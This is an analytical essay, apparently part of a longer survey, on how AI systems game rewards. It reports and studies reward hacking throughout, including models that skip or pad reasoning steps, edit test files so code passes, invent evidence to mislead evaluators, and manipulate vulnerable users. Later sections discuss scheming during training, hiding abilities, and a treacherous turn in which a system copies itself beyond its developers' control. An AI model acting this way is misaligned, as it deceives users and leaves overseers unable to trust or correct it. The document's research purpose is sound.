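In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how to combine step scores. They trained a process reward model on the human labels from OpenAI's study and used it to train several models on about 8,000 maths problems. One version valued a step by the sum of its own score and all later ones. The other used a close approximation of the lowest of those scores, so a solution was only as good as its worst step. Both versions used step scores from the same reward model.

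When the step scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The best version that used the minimum step score instead reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding correct answers alone.

One training example shows what went wrong. The model wrote three steps of general thinking about a problem, then six steps of a solution that contained mistakes. Summing the step scores gave the thinking steps credit of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave every solution step negative credit. Training therefore made the thinking more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely, and models trained this way learned to think about problems without solving them. Taking the minimum instead gave all nine steps negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first mistake.

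Using the minimum only delayed the hacking. At update 270, the process reward model's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the same thing happened in every run that relied on step scores alone. The models had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it scored each step without information about whether anything would follow. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%, but the same checks did not fix training with sums.

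In another of their failures, a poorly chosen baseline penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as one enormous step. If a system decides where its steps begin and end, it can remove the fine granularity that was supposed to make it easier to supervise, even though developers usually think of granularity as something they set.

Depending on how step scores are combined, a system can be pushed toward padding its work or toward skipping steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scheme where each step earns the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. These scores are never positive, so padding can't raise the total, but skipping steps can. Five careful steps at 0.98 each have a combined probability of about 0.90, so a single large step at 0.95 would score higher. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based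 LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists both too few steps and meaningless repetition among the commonly reported hacks.

A better rule for combining scores also can't correct a scorer that misjudges the steps. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes process reward models as increasingly used but understudied, and cites evidence that they often rely on superficial consistency rather than on whether one step follows from another. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that systems trained directly on these models' scores can exploit such errors without reasoning any better. The problem can appear even without training. In a search example from *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), a fixed model proposes several next steps and the software keeps the highest-scoring ones, including some that are logically flawed.

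Final-answer scoring isn't safe either. In another run by Cheng and colleagues, the answer checker marked some long and highly repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. But step scores give a system many more numbers to raise, and in these experiments it often found an easier way to raise them than solving the problem.

### Where the step scores come from

Human step labels are expensive, which is one reason so many step scores come from final results. *LeanPRM* (2026) names two methods that sample continuations of a partial solution, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. OmegaPRM does this on a larger scale with a tree search. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model to predict whether a solution will succeed, then labels each step by the relative change in that prediction. Gao and colleagues' process reward model also learned from automatically generated labels.

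This may do little harm for maths problems with reliable answers, but it's more worrying for agents that act in the world. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that in such tasks it is often unclear whether an individual action was correct, so developers have to estimate its correctness from eventual outcomes.

Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, and only two of eight continuations from its current position pass the tests. It then edits the test file so that every program passes. All eight continuations now succeed, so the edit scores 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75, probably the highest score in the episode. A single score at the end would also have rewarded the edit, but it would have taken many attempts to isolate which action led to the success. Scoring each step from results lets training isolate the hack faster and reward it more precisely.

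Some recent methods use neither human labels nor final results. *LeanPRM* uses labels based on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a verifier for ordinary written proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses code to check whether each operation satisfies its declared type. Such checks are harder to fool than a learned scorer, but they only cover properties that someone can state formally. It is easy to check that an email has the right format, for example, but much harder to check that it isn't manipulative.

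### What finer scoring makes possible

The best argument for scoring every step is that it's easier to judge a small piece of work than a large one. A reviewer who marks each of forty emails will probably read them all, while one who gives a single mark for the whole episode may skim. Separate marks also show which email was bad, so training can discourage that one without discouraging the other thirty-nine. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy as training on final answers.

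Examining the steps also reveals problems that don't show in the results. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that models guess answers and check them afterwards because a reward for matching the correct answer is the same whether the model guessed or derived it. The paper proposes penalising bad methods during training. It presents its explanation as a conjecture, and nobody has yet tested it in a controlled training experiment, but the trace errors that Uesato and colleagues found are consistent with it.

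A reviewer could also read the whole solution, notice the guess and lower its single mark. The unit a reviewer scores can differ from the unit they read. Someone who reads ten emails before giving one overall mark may catch a plan spread across them that someone scoring each email in isolation might miss. None of these experiments compared how often human reviewers catch serious misconduct under step-by-step and whole-episode scoring, so the claim that step-by-step scoring improves oversight is plausible but largely untested.

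Only training with a one-step horizon, as in the dashboard example, requires step scores, and even then it matters what the scores measure. If the company scores each of the email assistant's steps by the change in the user's expected rating, deleting the guest's reply still earns +4 and finding another restaurant still earns +3, so the assistant learns to delete the reply at any horizon. It learns otherwise only if the evaluator objects to the deletion itself.

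Cheng and colleagues and the MONA researchers both kept scoring individual steps but changed how later scores counted towards earlier steps. That change alone made a large difference to the hacking in both cases. Scoring every step can speed up learning and help an evaluator locate a mistake, but whether training rewards a hack depends on what the scores measure and how training combines them.

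## Is a human evaluator safer than a measured result?

In the maths experiments by Cheng and colleagues, checking some of the final answers stopped models from exploiting a learned judge of reasoning steps. But much of the appeal of narrow feedback comes from the idea that fooling a thoughtful person is harder than gaming a measured result.

### The case for measurement

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for training agents on measured results. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an agent's action without seeing its results. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates, so the expert's understanding limits its performance. They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment itself. A health assistant could earn reward when its user's resting heart rate and sleep improve,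 and a language tutor when its pupil does well in exams.

AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Their argument is mostly about capability, but measurement is also attractive for safety, because flattery doesn't change an instrument's reading. A confident tone doesn't affect a proof checker's result, and a heart-rate monitor shows the same reading whatever the assistant says about it. This applies only to instruments that haven't learned from people, since a reward model trained to predict human ratings may also learn that flattery raises them.

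Silver and Sutton distinguish feedback based on a result from feedback based on a prediction. People can give both kinds, so the distinction is not quite between people and instruments. In their terms, a person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty has given a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and expects a good cake has prejudged it. Their disagreement with the supporters of narrow feedback is therefore largely about whether to judge in hindsight or with foresight.

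Silver and Sutton accept that maximising a single measurement would not make an agent do whatever its user wants. They suggest using a neural network to calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, for example, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, which adjusts how the network selects and combines these signals. Silver and Sutton say that if an agent started to produce far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming the system. They say the approach can't guarantee perfect alignment, and they expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals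 by themselves.

### What a person can reject

The case for human judgement is that it can take into account how a result came about. Suppose the language tutor gets hold of next week's exam paper and drills its pupil on the answers. The pupil's score goes up, but the score doesn't show why. A teacher who reads the lessons can see what happened and refuse to reward the tutor. A developer could subtract points for using leaked papers, but only after thinking of that possibility, whereas the teacher can object to a method that nobody anticipated.

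Like the auditor of the dashboard, though, the teacher helps only if they notice the problem. To do so, they must look at the lessons as well as the exam result, and understand the lessons well enough to recognise what is wrong, which becomes harder as the tutor becomes more capable.

### How measured scores fail

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, looks for ways an agent could exploit Silver and Sutton's examples. If "steps taken" means the number on a wearable tracker, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the user wants to learn Spanish over five years, the agent could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. It could also spend the five years making copies of itself and accumulating money, in case either helped the user learn Spanish.

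Byrnes doesn't expect this from current systems. When an agent misbehaves in training now, developers switch it off and change the reward or the environment. He thinks this will keep working for some time and then fail suddenly, once an agent can plan well enough to treat being switched off or edited as one more obstacle. Such an agent might hide the problem until correction was no longer possible.

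He doesn't think the second level helps. He pictures a system with a hundred weights on signals such as profits, body mass index and Facebook likes, with human feedback setting the weights. If every combination rewards something dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it, choosing between them better doesn't help. He calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Rewarding human approval directly has the same weakness, because the agent could force people to approve or change them so that they approve more easily.

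This is a good argument against treating the two-level design as a solution. It is weaker as a prediction, because it assumes an agent that strongly pursues its reward and is capable enough to coerce people. Byrnes claims that every combination is dangerous, but he supports this with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any proposed reward function, not with a proof. His argument also gives no reason to prefer human evaluators, since he thinks a powerful agent could exploit their ratings just as it could a step counter.

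Silver and Sutton welcome agents that find effective strategies people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, where Silver also worked, designed MONA to stop agents from learning such strategies. Byrnes points out that both groups were describing the same phenomenon in very similar language.

Agents already exploit measured scores in less dramatic ways, as with the trivial tests in the MONA experiments and the hard-coded solutions that MIRI reported. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents had seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked.

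An agent that exploits a flaw in a measuring instrument, such as a test suite, is rewarded every time until somebody fixes the flaw. A human evaluator who discovers a trick can refuse to reward it the next time. But a fix to a test suite applies to every later run, while a new evaluator may fall for a trick that the previous one had learned to spot.

### Convincing people that wrong answers are right

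Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that human judgement can fail even when it covers only a single reply. They further trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training, using scores meant to reflect human judgement. They asked people to check the models' answers from before and after this training.

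In one task, the model answered reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The model picked one and argued for it, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide which was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and a student with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The student could run the program and write tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct decisions.

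After training, the evaluators approved of the models' answers more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming. The share of answers that were actually correct barely increased. The evaluators also became less accurate:

| Task | Source of the training score | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
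| Reading | Model of careful human evaluations | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of preferences from a public chatbot site | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each problem | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The last column compares answers from before and after training, using only problems that the model got wrong both times. With two options, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing.

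The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. Some programs were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluator wrote. Each of these tricks fits inside one reply, so it is a single-step reward hack that a one-step horizon wouldn't discourage.

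In the programming task, though, the training score was automated. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so they gave full marks to any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This score missed the same things a hurried evaluator would, and training on it produced programs that fooled hurried evaluators. The problem was how little the score checked, and automating it didn't solve that.

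The results are also weaker evidence against human judgement in general than they first appear. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which is a lot to search in three minutes. The correct answers to the reading questions also came from people, who worked in groups of three to five with no time limit. Still, the score in the first row of the table came from a model that had learned to imitate evaluations people made without time pressure. Those careful labels didn't prevent the problem once another model was trained against the imitation.

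### Users as evaluators

Developers can also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. These users are often the people the system is advising, and some are vulnerable. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated user feedback and found that the models reliably learned extreme manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

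A model can get higher ratings by manipulating only the users who prefer manipulative replies. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 98 rate an honest reply 8 out of 10 and a manipulative one 3, while the other two rate the honest reply 6 and the manipulative one 10.

| Behaviour | Total from 98 typical users | Total from 2 vulnerable users | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 784 | 12 | 7.96 |
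| Manipulative with everyone | 294 | 20 | 3.14 |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 784 | 20 | 8.04 |

Training favours targeted manipulation, even though the average rating rises by only 0.08. A developer who tested the system on a random sample of twenty users would probably not encounter either of the two being manipulated.

These experiments are two years old and used simulated users, but flattery has also been a problem in a widely used product. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, because the update was too flattering. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper about AI systems and well-being, treat such withdrawals as a sign that flattery is more than an edge case.

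They also review newer research on people who ask AI systems for personal advice. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that models endorse questionable ways of seeing a situation far more often than people do. According to Luettgau and colleagues (2025), users readily follow such advice, but it doesn't improve their well-being. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering models made users more dependent on them and less inclined to act in ways that benefit others.

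Anderson and colleagues attribute this partly to how developers collect feedback. Neither the rater nor the developer usually finds out what happened to the person who took the advice. Agreeing with someone tends to earn a good rating immediately, while the harm it does may appear weeks later. They describe a press report about a user who became absorbed in a delusion while talking with a chatbot for several days. The user mentioned growing stress and asked for sanity checks, but the chatbot continued the delusional story.

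One proposal is for companies to offer an optional mode that rewards delayed outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. The evaluator would still be human, but would report how things turned out. This creates a credit-assignment problem, because a person who feels better in June can't easily say which reply in March helped. The assistant could also exploit the new reward, since it could reduce regret either by giving better advice or by persuading people that their bad decisions had been good ones.

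### Showing evaluators what happened next

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea in which the consequences appear quickly. Its chatbots advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses.

In the shopping task, a user chooses one of three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, but the user has to ask about them. Suppose the user needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. The chatbot can get a good immediate rating by claiming that two of them do. The user buys one, finds out at home that it doesn't have 8K, and regrets the purchase.

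Ordinary preference training collects the rating before the user finds out how their decision turned out. Liang and colleagues had a second model simulate the user's purchasing decision and its outcome, then showed the outcome to the evaluator before asking for a score. In one version, the evaluator learned only some of the facts about the purchase, and in another it learned all of them. The evaluator was a large language model throughout training, and it made about 11,000 comparisons for each task.

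The study measured how well each user actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 product would have been enough scored 0.8. Under ordinary training on the shopping task, satisfaction ratings rose while this score fell below zero, but both rose when evaluators saw the outcomes.

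Two hundred people then tried the finished shopping chatbots, half using each version. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, gave a second rating on a five-point scale, and chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate scores | Trained on hindsight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
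| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is almost the same for both chatbots, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. People's immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on hindsight scores were correlated with how well they did, but there was no significant correlation for the other chatbot. The other chatbot's training had made the immediate rating much less useful as evidence of good advice.

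Here the narrower feedback is worse. An immediate rating is based on how the advice seems and ignores the results, as narrow feedback is supposed to do, and it rewarded deception. Both versions had the same kind of evaluator, so the difference came from the timing of the score, not from a switch from people to instruments.

The study has some important limits. The chatbots were tested with people but trained on feedback from simulated evaluators. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, so they couldn't use that rating to penalise a chatbot for wrongly talking them out of a good purchase. The outcomes were also simple facts about one product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages would need a more adaptable simulation.

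### The risk of multi-step hacks

Farquhar and colleagues don't dispute these results, but they answer that misleading a customer is a single-step reward hack and that hindsight scores allow multi-step ones. Their evidence is the loan experiment, in which scoring summaries by a frozen model's decisions brought the hacking back. For future systems much more capable than people, they think it would be safer to use foresight scores and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving evaluators AI help.

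The two findings are compatible because a system trained on foresight scores can gain by raising the evaluator's expectations, while one trained on hindsight scores can gain by influencing what the evaluator sees later. The shopping chatbot could easily raise expectations but could not easily influence the later result, because nothing it said could give a television a higher resolution. In the loan task, the agent could influence the later result because the frozen model responded to its tone.

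Liang and colleagues' theoretical argument relies on this kind of separation. The simulated outcome can come from a model with mistaken beliefs about the world, or even from the chatbot's own model of the world, as long as what the chatbot told the user doesn't change those beliefs. They suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that it includes which television the user bought but not what the chatbot said about it.

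This works for an adviser because the user takes the actions. An agent that sends emails or edits files changes the world directly, so a simulator that ignored its actions would have nothing to simulate. If the simulator includes its actions, the agent can affect the outcome that the evaluator sees, which removes the separation.

A useful experiment would therefore let a system do both. For example, a purchasing agent might be able to mislead its user about a product and, over several steps, influence the inspection report that later reveals the product's quality. Researchers could train it with immediate scores, immediate scores from an evaluator with AI assistance, and hindsight scores, keeping the one-step horizon and the evaluator's effort the same. They would then compare the number of misleading claims and corrupted reports under each kind of score, which neither paper does.

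The answer may also depend on the system. Farquhar and colleagues say that current systems probably don't need MONA, and Liang and colleagues tested small models that gave advice. A company could reasonably use hindsight scores for a shopping chatbot today but avoid them for a highly capable agent that runs its purchasing department.

### Protecting the score from tampering

Whether a person or an instrument gives the score, an agent may be able to change it afterward. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a partial defence. Normally the agent receives a score for the action it takes. With decoupled approval, the agent's policy selects two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the evaluator scores the other as a proposal. Training uses the score to reinforce or discourage only the proposal.

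Suppose an email assistant can either write an honest report, which its user would score at 6, or run a script that adds 10 points to the next score the software records. The user would give running the script a 2.

| Action carried out | Action scored | User's score | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Honest report | 6 | 6 |
| Honest report | Script | 2 | 2 |
| Script | Honest report | 6 | 16 |
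| Script | Script | 2 | 12 |

Ordinary training always scores the action the assistant carried out, so only the first and last rows occur. The script scores 12 and the honest report scores 6, so training reinforces the script. With decoupling, all four rows occur. If the assistant chooses each action half the time, the honest report averages (6 + 16)/2 = 11 and the script averages (2 + 12)/2 = 7. The script still inflates the recorded scores, but it raises both averages by 5, so the honest report still averages 4 points more.

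The same thing happens whatever the assistant's current habits are. If it runs the script with probability p, the averages are 6 + 10p and 2 + 10p. Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for policy-gradient training, a common method that adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to its score. For an action k that the evaluator scores in situation s, with a true score of δ and a distortion of c, the expected adjustment is

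E[δ × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

Here π(k | s) is the probability that the policy selects k, and ∇log π(k | s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The distortion can be written as a separate term because it doesn't depend on k. The last factor averages to zero because probabilities must add up to one, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The distortion term is therefore zero, which leaves only the true scores.

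This can work even if the evaluator doesn't recognise the tampering. In the example, the user has to prefer the honest report to the script, but doesn't have to know that the script changes scores. Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in REALab, a simulated 3D environment for studying tampering. Agents with ordinary training tampered with their feedback, while agents trained with decoupled approval did not, and still did the task well. The approval in these tests came from a calculation that gave accurate advice about the task but no information about tampering.

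The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose the assistant instead persuades its user that scripts like this one are a good idea, which adds 10 points only when the user is scoring the script. The honest report now averages 6 and the script averages (2 + 12)/2 = 7, so training reinforces the script even with decoupling. The assumption is more plausible for a number stored in a file than for a person's opinions, because persuasion usually makes someone think better of some actions than of others. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption excludes many realistic kinds of tampering. Tampering can also return in a version based on Q-learning if the implementation leaves out a correction for how often the evaluator scores each action.

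Decoupled approval also requires a one-step horizon and an evaluator who can judge an action's long-term value from a proposal. A person or a language model could judge a proposed email this way, but sales figures would be no use because an unsent email has no effect on sales. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method similar in spirit to MONA, but say it makes stronger assumptions.

### MONA without human evaluators

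No person scored anything during training in the main MONA experiments. The scores came from language models, tests, labels in the data and, in the gridworld, a calculation.

A one-step horizon prevented the multi-step hacks in all three tasks without a human evaluator. The score that brought the hacking back in the loan task was also automated, so replacing a person with a machine can't explain why it returned. Human evaluators might have been better than the language model at spotting weak tests, or easier for the agent to persuade, but Farquhar and colleagues didn't run a version with people.

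## Does narrow feedback produce a system with narrow aims?

The MONA experiments showed which behaviour a one-step horizon reinforces, but not what the trained agents were trying to achieve, if anything. Two systems can behave identically in training while having different aims. An email assistant that has only ever earned approval for its next email might care only about that approval, or it might also care about how the user's project turns out next year. It would write the same emails either way, as long as the emails that win approval are also the ones that help the project.

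### Goals that fit the same rewards

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. One of its examples is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) in a toy world, where an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

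Nothing was wrong with the rewards in this experiment, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. Narrower feedback would probably not have helped. While keys were scarce, an evaluator who scored each move in advance would have approved of picking up every key, so her scores would also have fitted both goals.

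Ngo and colleagues expect the same thing to happen with time. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. A more capable system might learn to follow instructions in general, including ones that take far longer to carry out than anything in its training. They suggest goals with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent. By the same reasoning, "win the user's approval" may be simpler than "win the user's approval for this step and ignore every later one". Theirs is a position paper, and they say many of its concepts are still abstract or informal.

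### Myopic training and myopic thinking

Ngo had similarly argued, in his 2020 debate with Shah, that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. The trained system could still choose its actions for their long-term consequences.

Suppose an evaluator scores each of an assistant's emails by how much she expects it to help a project over the coming year. To score well, the assistant has to work out which emails will help that far ahead. An assistant trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the project's final results needs the same skill. Both may therefore learn to plan a year ahead, although only the second one's training passes rewards from later results back to earlier actions.

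Shah agreed. He did not think myopic training was particularly likely to produce myopic thinking in a generally intelligent system, and he did not count that possibility as a major benefit of the training.

An assistant could still plan a year ahead without caring how the year turns out, if it planned only because the evaluator rewards good plans. To convey how strange such a system would be, Byrnes asks the reader of *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* to imagine writing an email while sincerely believing that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then judge the email at the Pearly Gates. The world doesn't end, and the reader starts the next email with the same belief. Even a lazy or corrupt employee is nothing like this, because they care at least a little about next week's meeting with the boss.

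Language models also learn to imitate people. *Non-myopia stories* lists six ways a system could come to care about the long term, including by simulating people who do. This is a problem for plain imitation, the narrowest method on Cotra's spectrum. In the 2020 discussion, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, hoped that a system could learn to work out only what its overseer would do at the current step. Another participant asked what in the training would favour such a system over one that had adopted the overseer's goals. If the overseer were trying to make a project succeed, for example, both systems would write much the same emails.

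### Small errors in approval

Shah's remaining argument for myopic training was that small errors in approval are less dangerous than small errors in a reward function. He was referring to what training rewards, not the goals a system might develop. Most simple long-run objectives, he argued, are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a slightly wrong objective still rewards gaining power. Approval almost never does, unless the evaluator thinks gaining power is a good idea.

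Ngo's evaluator who approves of whatever brings more berries is an exception. Suppose she expects 50 berries if the agent picks from the nearest bush, and 5,000 if it first takes control of the surrounding farms. If her approval is her forecast, taking the farms scores a hundred times higher. Even if her forecasts are perfectly accurate, her one-step score reproduces the long-run objective.

Alex Turner, who also studies AI safety, took a view closer to Shah's. He argued that approval rewards a long plan to gain power only if many separate judgements each favour the next step, whereas a single mistaken long-run objective can favour every step at once. Ngo replied that the judgements aren't separate if the evaluator bases them all on the same prediction about what will lead to a good outcome.

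Each argument seems right about a different kind of evaluator. An evaluator who objects to theft and deception in themselves would have to make many independent mistakes to approve the whole plan, while one who only forecasts results might make the same mistake at every step. The benefit Shah describes therefore depends on how the evaluator judges actions as well as on the horizon.

Shah also conceded that he did not expect myopic training to do much, if any, better than ordinary reinforcement learning when an agent is more capable than its overseer. In that case, the developer has to rely on the agent generalising well beyond anything the overseer can judge.

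### How one-step training could reinforce a long-term preference

Byrnes thinks such training could strengthen a preference about the distant future. In his lidar example, an auditor scores a proposed email to a supplier. Applied to that example, his argument is roughly as follows.

The system needs expectations about the future to predict the auditor's score, because her opinion of an email depends on what she expects the supplier to do. Her expectations are somewhat related to what the supplier would really do, so emails that would lead to cheaper lidar tend to score well. If the system develops a preference for cheaper lidar, or for anything else that usually goes with good proposals, that preference will help it write emails that score well. Training then reinforces the preference along with whatever else produced those emails. The next audit's score is enough for this, without any reward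 from a later step.

Byrnes concedes that training would correct the system if it ever gave up immediate reward to benefit later steps. Suppose the best-looking email would score 8, and another would score 6 but do more for the system's long-term aim. Each time the system sends the second email, it loses two points, and training weakens the preference behind that choice. But training has nothing to correct when the long-term aim and the audit favour the same email, which Byrnes expects to be the usual case.

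One of the MONA experiments supports the concession, since a network that had always cheated in the gridworld stopped doing so. But blocking the camera visibly wasted moves under a one-step horizon, and the network was far too simple to behave well during training and then go back to cheating afterward.

The danger comes when circumstances change and doing what the auditor would approve is no longer the best way for the system to pursue its long-term aim. The system might notice a way to copy itself to computers that the company doesn't control, where it could work on lidar, or whatever else it had come to like, without interference. An auditor would give this proposal a very low score, but if the system is competent enough to succeed on its first attempt, the score will come too late to prevent it. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn.

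Ngo and colleagues illustrate why training may fail to remove such an aim beforehand with two assistants that both want to send as many emails as possible. The user scores a useful email at 8 and a needless one at 2. The first assistant thinks only about the present, so it sends needless emails, earns 2s, and training changes it. The second thinks further ahead and understands that it is in training. It sends only useful emails and earns 8s, so training leaves its goal intact until it can send emails to every inbox it can reach. Training with a one-step horizon doesn't prevent this, because each useful email earns its 8 immediately.

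However, behaving well might not completely protect the second assistant's goal. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith suspects that by the end, the altruist would love good brickwork for its own sake. If an AI system's goals are similarly mixed up with its skills, training could keep changing those goals even while the system behaves well.

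Byrnes's argument also depends on advanced AI learning a model of the world and a way of valuing possible futures, much as he thinks a human brain does. He says readers who expect something closer to today's language-model agents may find his evaluation inaccurate. He further assumes that the system does a lot of hidden thinking within each step. If it did only a little, he would stop worrying about a treacherous turn, but he would also doubt that the system could do much useful work.

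Finally, Byrnes expects early preferences to persist. If several ways of valuing the future would explain past rewards equally well, he thinks a system will tend to keep the first one it finds. He would therefore prefer to intervene directly on a system's motivations, and he doesn't think one-step training makes that any easier. Karnofsky is more hopeful that removing the reward for seizing power would be substantial progress, and might even be enough. Byrnes's account of how long-term preferences could survive is plausible, but neither he nor Karnofsky has evidence about how often this would happen.

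### The length of an episode and the reach of a goal

Carlsmith separates the period that training covers from the period that a system's goals cover. He defines the "incentivized episode" as, roughly, the time over which an action's actual consequences can affect how training changes the system. For a training run from January to July, this can't exceed six months, and it is often much shorter. Its length depends on the optimisation horizon and on how long an evaluator waits before scoring.

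A system's goals can extend beyond the period covered by its training feedback. Suppose an agent learns to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. An agent that wants as many coins as possible in ten minutes and one that wants as many as possible ever will earn the same reward if they never have to choose between the two goals. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has never selected people for the effects their actions would have in a trillion years, although some people now try to influence the world on that timescale.

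He gives several reasons why goals might extend beyond the episode. Goals don't come with time limits by default, so a system that has five minutes for a maths problem may still care whether someone solves it afterwards. A system also may not think in calendar time. It might learn to finish a task within a hundred keystrokes, and it's unclear how that limit would carry over to work in the real world.

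However, training penalises a long-term goal whenever it costs reward within the episode. If the system spends its five minutes writing an open letter that urges the world to solve the problem this century, it gets no reward. Developers can also create such conflicts deliberately, for example by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more later and training it to refuse. Carlsmith thinks this should work best before the system understands that it is in training, because afterwards it might refuse only to avoid being changed.

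He suspects that longer episodes make long-term goals somewhat more likely, partly because a system trained on month-long tasks gets used to thinking about distant consequences. But he calls part of this a "very hazy" intuition, and points out that a month is still far shorter than a trillion years.

Developers may also deliberately use short episodes to instil long-term goals. For example, they could reward a system today for decisions they think will raise the company's profits next year. If they judge those decisions well enough, a system that cares about next year's profits may earn the highest reward. Carlsmith warns that developers may not be able to tell which long-term goal they are encouraging. They may see that a decision will make money but miss the harm it will do to other people, which an evaluator who waited for the results could have noticed.

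MONA's approval is very similar to this kind of reward. Farquhar and colleagues wanted far-sighted behaviour, but their scores can't show whether an agent cares about the rest of the task or only about the score. The two halves of the method may have opposite effects on what an agent learns to want, because the one-step horizon penalises giving up present reward for future reward, while approval rewards thinking carefully about the future.

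### Why short-term aims would be safer

Carlsmith thinks that if training produced a system that cared only about its reward in the current episode, it would be considerably less dangerous than one with long-term plans. Suppose no AI system could seize power for at least six months. A system that cared only about the next hour would have no reason to help prepare a takeover. If it learned that another system was preparing one, it would report the plan whenever reporting earned more reward.

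It would also be easier to study. Developers could offer it a real reward for misbehaving and see whether it accepted, whereas a system with long-term plans might decline and wait for a better opportunity. It would also have no reason to hide its abilities on a task with a checkable result. Carlsmith's example is asking a system to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. A system that wants reward in this episode will do so if it can, while one with long-term plans might pretend that it can't.

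A system with short-term aims can still do long-term work. Carlsmith imagines a user who wants to make a billion dollars in a year, legally and ethically, and asks an AI system for one step at a time. The system aims only for a high score on its current suggestion. If the user can recognise a good next step without being able to think of it, the system's best way to earn a high score is to suggest good steps. If the user can't recognise good steps, the system will suggest ones that look good but don't work. This would be bad for the user, but the suggestions wouldn't be part of a plan to give an AI system control. Byrnes also accepts that proposals which merely look better than they are won't lead to an AI catastrophe.

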